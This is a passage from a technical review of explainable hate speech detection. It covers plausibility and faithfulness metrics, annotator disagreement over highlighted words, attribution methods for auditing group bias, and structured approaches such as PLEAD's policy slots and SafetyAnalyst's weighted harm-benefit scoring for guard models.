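| Supervised rational attention | random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
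| Supervised rational attention | soft | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is a third measure of plausibility. It ranks a post's words by weight and equals 1 if all the words that people marked come before all the others. Unlike IoU-F1, it doesn't depend on how many words the model highlights.

The two measures can rank two models differently on the same post. Suppose the human rationale is "Cyclists" and "clowns". One model gives these words the two highest weights, which makes its AUPRC 1, but it also highlights three other words, so its IoU is 0.4, which counts as a miss. Another model ranks "selfish" first, then "clowns" and "Cyclists", and highlights those three. Its AUPRC is about 0.58, but its IoU is 0.67, which counts as a match.

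Across the ten English models, the correlation between IoU-F1 and AUPRC was 0.01. Masked rationale prediction with hard highlights ranked ninth of ten by IoU-F1 but fourth by AUPRC. The version with union highlights ranked fifth by IoU-F1 but last by AUPRC. Reporting only one of these measures could therefore make either version look clearly more plausible than the other.

The correlation of 0.01 is based on only ten models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. Also, the English scores for the three existing methods match those in the original papers to three decimals. Retraining would be unlikely to reproduce them that closely, so these scores may come from different code or a different split of the data. Without those three models, the correlation is about 0.33, close to the 0.35 that the team found for Portuguese. IoU-F1 and AUPRC are probably related,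 but too weakly for one to replace the other.

The two measures that compare sets of words, IoU-F1 and token-F1, were more consistent, with correlations of 0.78 in English and 0.90 in Portuguese. But two measures of faithfulness, ordinary sufficiency and the newer variant without a cut-off, were negatively correlated (−0.46 in English and −0.21 in Portuguese), so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other.

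One way to choose a measure is by what users will see. If a moderation tool highlights a fixed set of words, a measure of that set is appropriate. If it shades words with more weight more darkly, AUPRC is closer to what a moderator would see.

### Whether soft rationales are better

*Disagreeing Rationales* concludes that softer representations, including unions, generally do better. In English, supervised rational attention got its best token-F1 and AUPRC from soft highlights, but its best IoU-F1, 0.557, came from training on randomly sampled tokens, which also gave the lowest accuracy. Since training on random tokens can produce the best IoU-F1, a lead of a few hundredths on this measure means little.

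In Portuguese, hard highlights were best for supervised rational attention on all three measures:

| Highlights | IoU-F1 | Token-F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Soft | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

This may be because the two Portuguese experts agreed more often, so that combining their highlights by majority discarded less information.

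The soft models also learned from vote shares instead of majority labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the highlights. In English, the combined change brought supervised rational attention's predictions closer to the annotators' votes, lowering the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 for identical distributions) from 0.180 to about 0.12. However, the same method reached 0.124 with majority labels and union highlights.

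One English post insults supporters of immigration and of Muslim refugees. Two annotators called it hateful, and both marked "illegal". The third called it offensive and marked "idiot" and "refugees" instead. The model with hard training labelled the post "hateful" and selected exactly the words that a majority had marked. The model with soft training selected exactly the words that at least one annotator had marked, but it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hateful" 0.3, roughly the reverse of the annotators' vote.

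People also disagree when they judge finished explanations. The team asked five people to rate, from 1 to 5, the plausibility of the highlights that a soft model had produced for 40 posts. One post joked that girls joining the Boy Scouts should bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". Two people gave its highlights a 4, and the others gave 3, 2 and 1.

### Reviewing the model's apparent errors

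The labels need scrutiny too. Eilertsen and colleagues found that their model disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels (56%) to be problematic. Some posts labeled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labeled "hateful" had no clear target. The labels also didn't distinguish consistently between offensive and hateful posts.

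When Eilertsen and colleagues removed these 335 posts, accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814. The increase is weak evidence about the model, because the review covered only posts on which the model and the label disagreed. Removing any 335 of the model's errors would have raised accuracy by at least as much. Some labels among the other 1,325 posts are presumably wrong too, and there the model was marked correct for making the same mistake as the annotators. A fairer review would also include posts on which the model and the label agreed, and would hide the model's answers from the reviewers.

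Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered scores are not comparable with other models' scores, and that some of the 335 cases may be legitimate disagreements. But those cases make up 17% of the test set. Even if only a third of them are mislabeled, that share of the test set is larger than the accuracy gap between the best and worst models in the English table above.

### Other languages and other sources of highlights

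Several recent methods also train on highlights but obtain them differently. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) collected human highlights for 6,004 posts in Hindi, 4,492 in Telugu and 6,334 in English. It first trained a model's attention on these highlights, then on importance scores computed from the model's own outputs for single words, word pairs and triples. The final explanation combines the model's top words with words chosen by Llama 3.1, an open language model.

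The published formula for the importance scores compares the model's output for a word alone with its output for the whole post, and gives the word a high score if the two differ. A word like "are" would then score higher than an insult that is enough to produce the label by itself. The formula would make sense if the model were instead run on the post with the word deleted, which may be what Rehman and colleagues intended.

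| Language | Accuracy | Token-F1 | IoU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.888 | 0.623 | 0.319 |
| Hindi | 0.875 | 0.434 | 0.267 |
| English | 0.860 | 0.513 | 0.309 |

The accuracy was the highest of any system they tested in each language. For Hindi, Llama 3.1 on its own had almost the same token-F1 (0.426) and a higher IoU-F1 (0.306), but an accuracy of only 0.517. It could find the words people would mark in a hateful post but could not reliably recognize which posts were hateful. On HateXplain, Rehman and colleagues report an IoU-F1 of 0.314, above the other systems in their paper but well below the 0.539 of supervised rational attention.

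*ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026), a method for Chinese, needs no human highlights for training. Chinese models usually process one character at a time, so attribution methods tend to pick out scattered characters instead of whole expressions. *ToxiTrace* therefore trains an ordinary classifier, extracts the stretches of text to which its output is most sensitive, and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to correct their boundaries. Further training then makes the classifier more sensitive to the characters Gemini selected.

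They tested the highlights on a separate dataset of 2,533 annotated texts, counting an extracted highlight as correct if it covered more than half of the annotated one. F1 rose from 65.1 to 77.9, close to Gemini's own 80.4. Accuracy on COLD, a Chinese dataset of offensive language, rose from 82.7% to 83.8%. Extracting the highlights took about 2 minutes, against 14.5 minutes for Qwen3-8B, a language model that performed about as well.

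Li and colleagues also checked faithfulness against a random baseline. Masking the highlighted characters lowered the model's confidence more than it lowered the ordinary classifier's. Masking the same number of random characters slightly raised the model's confidence, from 0.887 to 0.902. ToxiTrace avoids disagreement between annotators in training only because Gemini is the sole annotator.

*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used union highlights in English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It compared four attribution methods by training a model to make each method's scores match the human highlights. Accuracy rose by at most two points over ordinary training, from 0.78 to 0.80 in English and from 0.84 to 0.86 in Hinglish.

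In English, attention matched the highlights best, with an IoU of up to 0.38. But removing the words chosen by integrated gradients, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word, lowered confidence by up to 0.74, compared with 0.64 for attention. The most plausible method was again not the most faithful. It is unclear which method matched the highlights best in Hinglish, because LIME had the highest IoU in the main results, 0.27, but according to an appendix, attention was best in both languages.

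### One agreed rationale or several

A single agreed rationale is easier to use. A platform that removes a post usually needs to give its author one reason, and moderators should give similar reasons for similar posts. Some disagreement is also error, as Schouten and colleagues found when they reviewed annotations of Reddit comments. Careful training can reduce it. In Rehman and colleagues' first rounds, agreement between annotators was 61% to 80%. After more guidance and a second round of annotation, agreement corrected for chance was between 0.81 and 0.85 in all three languages.

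But higher agreement doesn't prove that the highlights are more accurate. If the guidelines require annotators to mark insults, an annotator who objects mainly to "ruin everything" will learn to mark "clowns" instead. The dataset will be more consistent but will no longer record that person's objection.

That matters if disagreement reflects people's values. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that annotators' moral values shape their disagreements about hate speech, and warns that combining labels can hide minority views. *Disagreeing Rationales* adds that the outvoted annotators may be best placed to recognize subtle harm.

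Acting on these differences is harder. Vargas and colleagues had two experts mark the words in Portuguese comments that express moral concerns such as harm or betrayal. They then trained supervised rational attention on the first expert's marks and left out the second's. IoU-F1 rose by 0.074 and accuracy by 0.0004.

Soft rationales keep more of the disagreement, but not all of it. In the complaint about cyclists, "selfish", "ruin" and "everything" each have a value of 0.33, which could mean that one annotator marked all three words or that three annotators marked one each. The value would also be the same for a considered minority opinion and a slip. None of these methods has an equivalent of the severity term in Kennedy and colleagues' Rasch model. Such a term could help to distinguish an annotator who marks many words in every post from a post that contains many offensive words.

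The better policy is to publish each annotator's highlights separately and combine them only when a particular use requires it. A developer can then train on the majority where annotators mostly agree, as in the Portuguese data, and still check the model against each annotator. For example, a model that highlights "clowns", "ruin" and "everything" matches annotator 3's highlights exactly, but would appear to fail if compared only with the majority rationale, because its IoU with that rationale is 0.25.

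## Using a classifier's highlights to find its biases

Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless posts just because they mention a group. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that, among machine-written texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful but also flagged 508 that were not. The false alarms from classifiers in the study included a sentence that begins "Gay people are awesome". If the word "gay" triggers the label, a faithful rationale should include it, and a developer who sees it there can try to correct the classifier.

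### Penalizing reliance on group names

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, turned this idea into a training method. (They are a different team from the Kennedy and colleagues behind Measuring Hate Speech.) They scored each word with an attribution method called sampling and occlusion. A language model replaces the neighboring words with other plausible ones, and the word's importance φ (phi) is the average fall in the classifier's hate score when the word is then masked. Training adds a penalty for the importance of group names:

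total loss = label loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers every word w in the post that is on a list of 25 group names, such as "muslim", "black" and "women". The penalty is 4α if masking "muslim" lowers the hate score by 2 on average, and 0.25α if it lowers the score by 0.5. Because φ averages over many contexts, the classifier can still learn that a group name matters next to a word like "vermin".

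To count false alarms, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing these names and assumed that none were hateful. The table shows averages over ten runs of BERT trained on Gab posts.

| Training | F1 on Gab posts | False alarms on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Group names deleted from every text | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Penalty with α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% |
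| Penalty with α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% |

The stronger penalty prevented as many false alarms as deleting the names did, and lowered F1 by about one point instead of four and a half.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Report* and found the effect less dependable. On Gab data with α = 0.1, false alarms fell from 29.5% to 25.4%, a somewhat smaller drop than in the original study. On data from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, false alarms rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.1%, whereas the original study had reported a fall from 7.7% to 4.6%. They did not report a Gab run with α = 1, the setting that had more than halved the false alarms.

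### How SHAP and integrated gradients share out credit

Attribution methods define a word's influence in different ways. SHAP borrows its definition from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes it as the average effect of adding a word to every possible subset of the other words:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

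Here n is the number of words, S is a subset of the words that excludes word i, and f is the classifier's output when only the words in brackets are present. The fraction weights each subset by the probability that exactly its words come before word i in a random ordering.

Suppose a classifier gives a post a score of 0.9 if it contains both "immigrants" and "vermin", and 0.1 otherwise. Adding "immigrants" before "vermin" doesn't change the score, and adding it after "vermin" raises the score by 0.8. Its SHAP score is the average of these changes, 0.4. "Vermin" also gets 0.4, by the same calculation.

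Integrated gradients starts from a blank input and fades in all the words together. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each word, then adds up the results for that word. Suppose a and b measure how far "immigrants" and "vermin" have faded in, from 0 to 1, and the classifier computes 0.1 + 0.8ab³. When each word is either fully present or fully absent, the classifier gives the same scores as before, but integrated gradients assigns 0.2 to "immigrants" and 0.6 to "vermin".

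Each method's scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full post and the blank one. The methods disagree on individual words even though we know the classifier's exact formula, because SHAP uses only the classifier's outputs with words present or absent, while integrated gradients also uses its behavior in between, where no real text exists.

Formal requirements don't settle which is right. *MUTEX* (2026), a system that highlights toxic words in Urdu, cites two that integrated gradients satisfies: a feature that changes the prediction must get a nonzero score, and the scores must depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. SHAP's scores in this example also satisfy both.

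### Necessary words and sufficient words

The word "important" is as ambiguous here as it was for the deletion tests. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, therefore give each word two scores. Necessity is high if changing the word tends to change the label. Sufficiency is high if the label tends to stay the same when other words change. (This differs from the sufficiency score used for HateXplain, where lower is better.)

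In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. Its sufficiency should be low, because mentioning women is not hateful. Balkır and colleagues estimate both scores by masking sets of words and having a language model trained on harmless texts fill the gaps. This mostly avoids the broken sentences that make deletion tests hard to interpret.

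One classifier labeled both "These women disgust me so much" and "These Muslims disgust me so much" as hateful. In the first sentence, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 and "women" a sufficiency of 0.30. In the second, "disgust" had a necessity of only 0.20 and "Muslims" a sufficiency of 1, which means the classifier would have flagged almost anything about Muslims.

Its errors on other sentences confirmed this. It flagged 78% of neutral or positive statements about Muslims, but only 2% of those about women. The table compares six BERT classifiers, each named after the first author of its training data and the kind of label it learned. The last three columns show each score for "Muslims", averaged over hateful sentences.

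| Classifier | Harmless statements about Muslims flagged | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, abuse | 22% | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Davidson, hate | 78% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Founta, hate | 78% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Founta, abuse | 78% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Vidgen, hate | 82% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Vidgen, abuse | 96% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

SHAP gives nearly the same score to two classifiers whose false-alarm rates are 22% and 78%. LIME's scores rise in the same order as the false-alarm rates, but they are so close to zero that a developer examining any one of these classifiers would see no problem. For sentences about women, LIME's scores don't even follow that order. Sufficiency does best, partly because it measures what happens when a group's name appears among words typical of harmless posts, which is close to measuring false alarms directly.

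### Finding biased predictions, choosing a model, training a fairer one

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, to detect toxicity, and prompted three small chat models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to do the same. The comments came from two datasets and mentioned groups defined by race, gender or religion. They applied 16 variants of attribution methods, including attention, SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion, which deletes one word at a time. For each comment, they recorded the largest absolute score each method gave to any word naming a group.

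They measured bias in two ways. Individual unfairness is the change in the model's confidence when another group replaces the one in the comment:

individual unfairness = | confidence for the original − average confidence for the swapped versions |

If a model is 80% confident that a comment about Muslims is toxic, but 60% and 70% confident for the versions about Christians and Jews, the unfairness is 15 points. The second kind of measure takes each group's accuracy, false-alarm rate or rate of missed toxic comments and adds up the groups' distances from the average. For example, false-alarm rates of 10% and 16% give a gap of 6 points.

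Explanations helped to find biased predictions, though how much depended on the method and the model. The table shows how strongly the scores for racial terms correlated with individual unfairness. It also shows comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, in points.

| Attribution method | BERT: correlation | BERT: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
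| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 22.5 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.5 | 0.14 | 10.3 |
| Integrated gradients, size | 0.57 | 4.8 | 0.25 | 12.3 |
| Gradient, size | 0.50 | 4.8 | 0.32 | 12.3 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.45 | 10.7 | 0.04 | 14.2 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 11.5 |

A model represents each word by many numbers. Gradient methods score each number, and these scores are then combined into one for the word. Averaging lets positive and negative scores cancel, while measuring their overall size ignores sign. For integrated gradients, averaging did better than size on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, but was worse at finding bias. A developer looking for bias therefore can't choose a method by its faithfulness score alone.

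A rough ranking can be useful even when the correlations look weak, as they do for Qwen3-4B. When Wang and colleagues split 4,000 of its predictions by gradient size, average unfairness was 5.02 points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower. An auditor who checked only the upper half would have covered about 98% of the total unfairness. Some of this difference may reflect confidence instead of bias, because when a model assigns a very high probability to its answer, both its gradients and the effect of swapping a word tend to be small.

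Asking Qwen3-4B whether bias had influenced its answers worked much worse. It answered yes in only 86 of the 4,000 cases, and these were less unfair on average than the rest.

Explanations did not reliably identify the fairest model. Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of each trained model, and four prompts for each chat model, by their average reliance on group words. No attribution method consistently predicted unfairness on new comments as well as measuring unfairness on a validation set. Measuring it also takes little compute, since it only requires running the model on comments with the group swapped, whereas occlusion, an attribution method, took over four seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B. The team suggests that methods for reducing bias also change how attribution scores behave, which makes the scores hard to compare between models. Edin and colleagues raised a similar problem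 with comparing deletion scores.

Explanations could help to train a fairer model, but not by every measure. As in the earlier work on group names, the team penalized models for relying on group words. Across models, the penalty consistently narrowed the gaps in missed toxic comments, usually with little loss of accuracy. But it could also widen the gap in false alarms. When the team used integrated gradients to reduce racial bias in BERT, one version of the penalty cut the gap in missed toxic comments from 8.9 to 2.1 points. Another version widened the gap in false alarms from 1.0 to 3.7 points, even though the team had tuned that model to balance accuracy against this gap. A platform worried about silencing one group more than another might prefer the model without the penalty.

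Such training can also make highlights less useful for finding bias. Attention became much worse at revealing bias after the penalty, especially when the penalty was on attention itself. Occlusion and most of the size-based methods still worked. A developer who trains against one attribution method should therefore audit the model with another, or by swapping the groups mentioned in the text.

### When attribution methods disagree

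Attribution methods often disagree. Qureshi and colleagues compared how four of them ranked the words in the same posts, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The best-matched pair, attention and a simple gradient method, reached only about 0.45, meaning they put roughly 72% of word pairs in the same order. LIME's agreement with the others was near zero or negative.

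In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a RoBERTa classifier trained on news comments. They report that SHAP concentrated on a few explicit words, such as insults, while integrated gradients spread credit over many more. For one harmless comment, integrated gradients gave its highest scores to "away", "war" and "to". Dhara and Sheth interpret the wider spread as sensitivity to context, but it could also be noise. They don't show both methods' scores for the same comment, so readers can't check how much the two differed on any one decision.

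Other comparisons describe the same methods differently. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), which classified the sentiment of reviews, integrated gradients clearly picked out emotional words, while SHAP was noisy. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that both methods produced short, concentrated lists of words. So a developer can't assume that either method will behave the same way on a new classifier.

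One response is to test the methods on the classifier in question. Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026) did this without needing human rationales in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*. They removed the words that each method selected, as in the comprehensiveness test, but measured the fall in F1 instead of in confidence. They used the Instagram comments in HateBRXplain, whose human highlights let them check plausibility separately. The table shows their results for XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

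| Source of the removed words | Average number removed | Fall in F1 (points) | Overlap with human highlights (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.2 | 37 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 4.2 | 28 | 0.40 |
| Human annotators | 5.5 | 27 | – |
| Random choice | 4.2 | 18 | 0.21 |

Removing the four words SHAP highlighted hurt the classifier most, about twice as much as removing four random words. But SHAP's words matched the human highlights less well than random words did, and scoring the methods by that match would have favored LIME.

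The results for their other tree-based classifier, a random forest, are harder to interpret. SHAP produced a fall of 39 points, but it removed almost 12 words per comment from comments that average only 12 to 15 words, while LIME removed about four. Carvalho and colleagues also counted comments with too few words left as not offensive, which by itself lowers F1 on offensive comments.

They also had two language models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, classify the comments and name the words that justified their labels. Removing those words lowered F1 by 20 to 23 points, and they concluded that such explanations are less faithful than SHAP or LIME. But they tested SHAP, LIME and random removal only on the tree-based classifiers, so the difference may come from the classifiers rather than the explanations.

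The removal scores have the usual flaws of deletion tests, and they don't show which method is best for finding bias. SHAP did best in the Portuguese study but worst in Wang and colleagues' table.

When two highlighting methods disagree and nobody knows the true cause of the label, a developer should treat each set of highlights as a hypothesis to test. A platform shouldn't tell a user that a post was removed because of a highlighted word if another reasonable method would have highlighted a different one. Agreement between methods is somewhat better evidence, but methods with similar designs can share the same flaw.

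Bias against groups can be tested directly, without an attribution method, so the result doesn't depend on how word importance is defined. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) changed only the group named in hateful sentences and checked whether a language model's verdict changed. The verdict changed for 10.5% of the sentence templates with Hy4 Preview, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. Hy4's miss rate was also 8.3 percentage points higher for hateful statements about women than for otherwise identical statements about other groups.

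But swapping groups can only reveal biases that someone thought to look for. "Nitrous" and "niro" were among the 20 words that Kennedy and colleagues found most important to their original BERT classifier, probably because BERT splits rare words into pieces and these two share a piece with a racial slur. Nobody would have thought to swap "nitrous", but once it appears in the highlights, a developer can check whether the classifier wrongly treats it as toxic by running a few harmless sentences about nitrous oxide through it.

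## Computing the label from the explanation: PLEAD and SafetyAnalyst

Developers can avoid guessing which words led to a label by having the model produce an explanation first, in a prescribed form. A fixed rule then computes the label using only that explanation, so this last step is faithful by construction. Measuring Hate Speech similarly computes its score from ten predicted answers.

### Turning a policy into slots

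The survey *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019) proposed that an explainable system should establish a post's intent, point to the abusive language and identify the target. In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) built a dataset and a model around similar elements, which they took from a written policy.

Their argument for using a policy starts with three short posts. If a classifier has learned that "Immigrants are parasites" is abusive and "I love artists" is not, those examples are not enough to determine whether "Artists are parasites" is hate speech. A moderator with a policy can decide, because the policy protects people on grounds such as race, religion and immigration status, but not profession.

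Calabrese and colleagues used a hate speech policy from Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They divided it into "intents" (the kinds of violation) and "slots" (the elements each violation requires).

| Intent | Required slots |
|---|---|
| Dehumanization | target, protected characteristic, dehumanizing comparison |
| Threat | target, protected characteristic, threatening speech |
| Derogation | target, protected characteristic, derogatory opinion |
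| Support for hate crimes | hateful person, group or event; expression of support |

A post is hateful if it fills every slot of at least one intent and leaves the separate "negative stance" slot empty. That slot is for counter-speech, in which someone repeats a hateful opinion to reject it. The next table applies the rule to two examples from the paper and one invented example.

| Slot | "Artists are parasites" | "Immigrants are parasites" | "It's nonsense that immigrants are parasites" |
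|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Artists | Immigrants | immigrants |
| Protected characteristic | – | Immigrants | immigrants |
| Dehumanizing comparison | are parasites | are parasites | are parasites |
| Negative stance | – | – | It's nonsense |
| Label | not hateful | hateful (dehumanization) | not hateful |

The first column explains why an insulting post is not hate speech, since it names no protected characteristic. HateXplain has no such explanations for its normal posts.

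The slots also make it easier to change the policy. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) tested explanations of this kind with social media moderators, whose platform also banned threats and harassment against unprotected groups. The researchers could use the slots to find posts labelled harmless that contained threats or derogatory opinions, but they had to check by hand which of these were aimed at people, since a target can also be an animal or a house.

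### Annotating the posts

The dataset, PLEAD (Policy-aware Explainable Abuse Detection), contains 2,635 hateful and 900 harmless posts in English. They come from an earlier dataset whose contributors wrote posts to fool a classifier, so they are harder to classify than typical posts. Most of the harmless posts either fill all but one of an intent's slots or contain counter-speech.

Three crowd workers marked the words that filled each slot. For a hateful post, the workers already knew which rule it broke and whom it targeted, so they only had to find the words. They had to pass a quiz to take part, and another after every 30 posts.

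Calabrese and colleagues measured agreement between two annotators by dividing the length of the longest word sequence both had marked by the length of the longer marked span. If one person marks "are parasites" and another marks only "parasites", agreement is 50%. In posts labeled as derogation, average agreement was 65% for targets but 46% for derogatory opinions. Some of the disagreement came from annotators marking different phrases that both expressed such an opinion. An expert reviewed half of the annotations and, for hateful posts, approved more than 90% in every slot.

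### Right labels from wrong structures

The main model builds on BART and first writes a sketch of which slots a post fills, then supplies the words. Systems that sort requests by intent usually predict the intent first and use it to look for the slots. Calabrese and colleagues put the slots first so that the explanation would not be a post-hoc justification like the implied statement in Sap and colleagues' GPT-2 system.

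The table compares this model with a BERT model that assigns slots to individual words and with plain RoBERTa classifiers. The first column of scores gives F1 computed on the parts of each structure.

| System | Parts of the structure (F1) | Structures exactly right | Intent (F1) | Hateful or not (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART with sketches | 53.0 | 13.9% | 57.2 | 74.8 |
| BERT, word by word | 35.3 | 0% | 52.4 | 76.8 |
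| RoBERTa, label only | – | – | – | 80.0 |

The structured model scored about five points below RoBERTa on the label. Some of that gap may come from the different starting models rather than from the structure.

An exact match is a strict test, because one extra word in one slot fails it. When Calabrese and colleagues compared one annotator's structures with the others' on harmless posts, only 22% matched exactly. But the BERT model never produced an exact structure, and it still predicted the label better than the BART model. The rule checks only whether a slot contains something, so a model can get the label right even when it fills the slots with the wrong words.

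Two errors show when extracting the wrong words affects the label. In a post about keeping foxes away from pets' food, the model named the target as "apes", but the rule still returns "not hateful" because the protected characteristic is empty. In a post criticizing couples who adopt, the model filled both the target and the protected characteristic with "women", who were not the subject of the post. It also found a derogatory opinion, so the rule returns "derogation". A moderator could spot this mistake in seconds, which is an advantage over a classifier that gives only a score.

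Calabrese and colleagues hoped that the policy would steer models away from accidental patterns. They had trained five RoBERTa classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Their F1 scores were all between 79.0 and 80.7, but their accuracy on positive sentences about groups ranged from 23% to 76%. The structured model does not clearly solve this problem. It scored 45.8 on AAA, a test that alters posts to mislead classifiers, while the RoBERTa models averaged 49.2. Calabrese and colleagues note that the test is sometimes unfair, because adding "#kill" to a harmless post about a group can make it hateful, but AAA still counts the old label as correct.

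Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) later tested the slots more directly in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*. They suspected that a model might recognize an expression only alongside its usual targets. Comparisons with terrorists, for example, are often aimed at Muslims. They used language models to generate roughly 364,000 posts in which each expression appears equally often with every target and every label. They then trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, to find threats.

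| Training posts | F1 on PLEAD | F1 on balanced posts |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| Balanced posts | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The model trained on PLEAD lost 17 points when the usual combinations disappeared. The synthetic posts are sometimes clumsy, but training on them lowered performance on the human-written posts by less than a point, so clumsiness is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The model seems to have filled the threat slot partly by using the rest of the post. The rule cannot reveal this because it only receives the filled slot.

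### Adding up harms and benefits

PLEAD's rule works on what a post says. Whether an AI system should answer a request depends more on what might happen next. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, therefore compute the label from predicted consequences. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues behind ToxiTrace.)

Their system imagines that an AI model has complied with the request, and then lists:

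1. the people and institutions that the answer may affect;
2. the actions that might harm or benefit each of them;
3. the effects of each action, with a likelihood (low, medium or high), an extent (minor, significant, substantial or major) and a note on whether the effect is immediate.

Five large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 18.5 million such entries for 18,901 prompts. Li and colleagues used them to train two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one to list harms and the other to list benefits. A separate formula then adds up all the effects:

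harmfulness = Σ γ × W[action] × W[likelihood] × W[extent] × W[immediacy]

- W[action] is the weight of the kind of harmful action, such as deception or defamation; for benefits it is −1.
- W[likelihood], W[extent] and W[immediacy] are larger for likelier, more serious and more immediate effects, or at least no smaller.
- γ (gamma) contains discounts for benefits and for delayed effects.

The system labels a prompt unsafe if the total is above 0. The formula has 28 adjustable weights, all between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues chose the values that best reproduced the labels of 500 prompts, half of them harmful.

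The fitted formula relies much more on the likelihoods in an explanation than on the extents or benefits. Li and colleagues shuffled one kind of entry at a time and measured F1 on the ordinary prompts of WildGuardTest, a benchmark for guard models. Shuffling the likelihoods lowered F1 from 90.9 to 82.0, while shuffling the extents lowered it only to 90.7 and shuffling the benefits to 89.9. The extent shown beside a harm, such as "substantial", therefore usually made little difference to the verdict, though a reader may assume that it mattered.

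### Changing a weight

SafetyAnalyst gives one example prompt, "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", a score of −0.05, which is just low enough for the system to label it safe. For comparison, a quarter of the prompts in the paper's main dataset score below −1.34 and a quarter score above 3.71.

The table shows the three largest harms, all of which involve deception, and the three largest benefits. In the last column, the weight for deception is 20% higher, as a company might set it for a service whose users are easy targets for fraud.

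| Effect | Original weights | Deception weight raised by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals suffer socially, for example in reputation | 0.21 | 0.252 |
| Individuals lose money | 0.07 | 0.084 |
| Businesses lose money | 0.07 | 0.084 |
| Businesses can warn their customers | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Businesses can improve their security training | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| The user can recognize scams | −0.13 | −0.13 |
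| All other effects together | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Total | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Label | safe | unsafe |

The last column assumes that no other effect involves deception. If other harms do, the new total is even higher and the new label stays the same. The company can see why the label changed, and the new weight applies to every other prompt that involves deception. With an ordinary guard model, the company would have to change the instructions or retrain the model, and then test what else had changed.

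The available weights limit these adjustments. Li and colleagues also suggest that a business could raise the weight of financial loss, but none of the 28 weights applies to a type of effect, so this would require adding one to the formula.

### The 2024 benchmark results

Li and colleagues compared SafetyAnalyst with other systems on public collections of prompts. SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 of 81.2. GPT-4 scored 81.6, and WildGuard, the best of the other specialized guard models, scored 71.7.

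| Benchmark | Prompts | WildGuard | SafetyAnalyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 99.5 | 88.8 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 99.7 | 96.1 |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary | 960 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 85.5 | 79.6 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 58.2 | 75.4 |

The averages weight each benchmark by its size, so SORRY-Bench has more than half of the weight. If all six rows count equally, WildGuard averages 87.0 and SafetyAnalyst 86.6. WildGuard also did better on both parts of WildGuardTest, the only benchmark here that includes safe prompts as well as unsafe ones. On the others, a system that flagged every prompt would get a perfect score. SafetyAnalyst is competitive with the plain guard models of its time, but these figures don't show that listing consequences makes labels more accurate.

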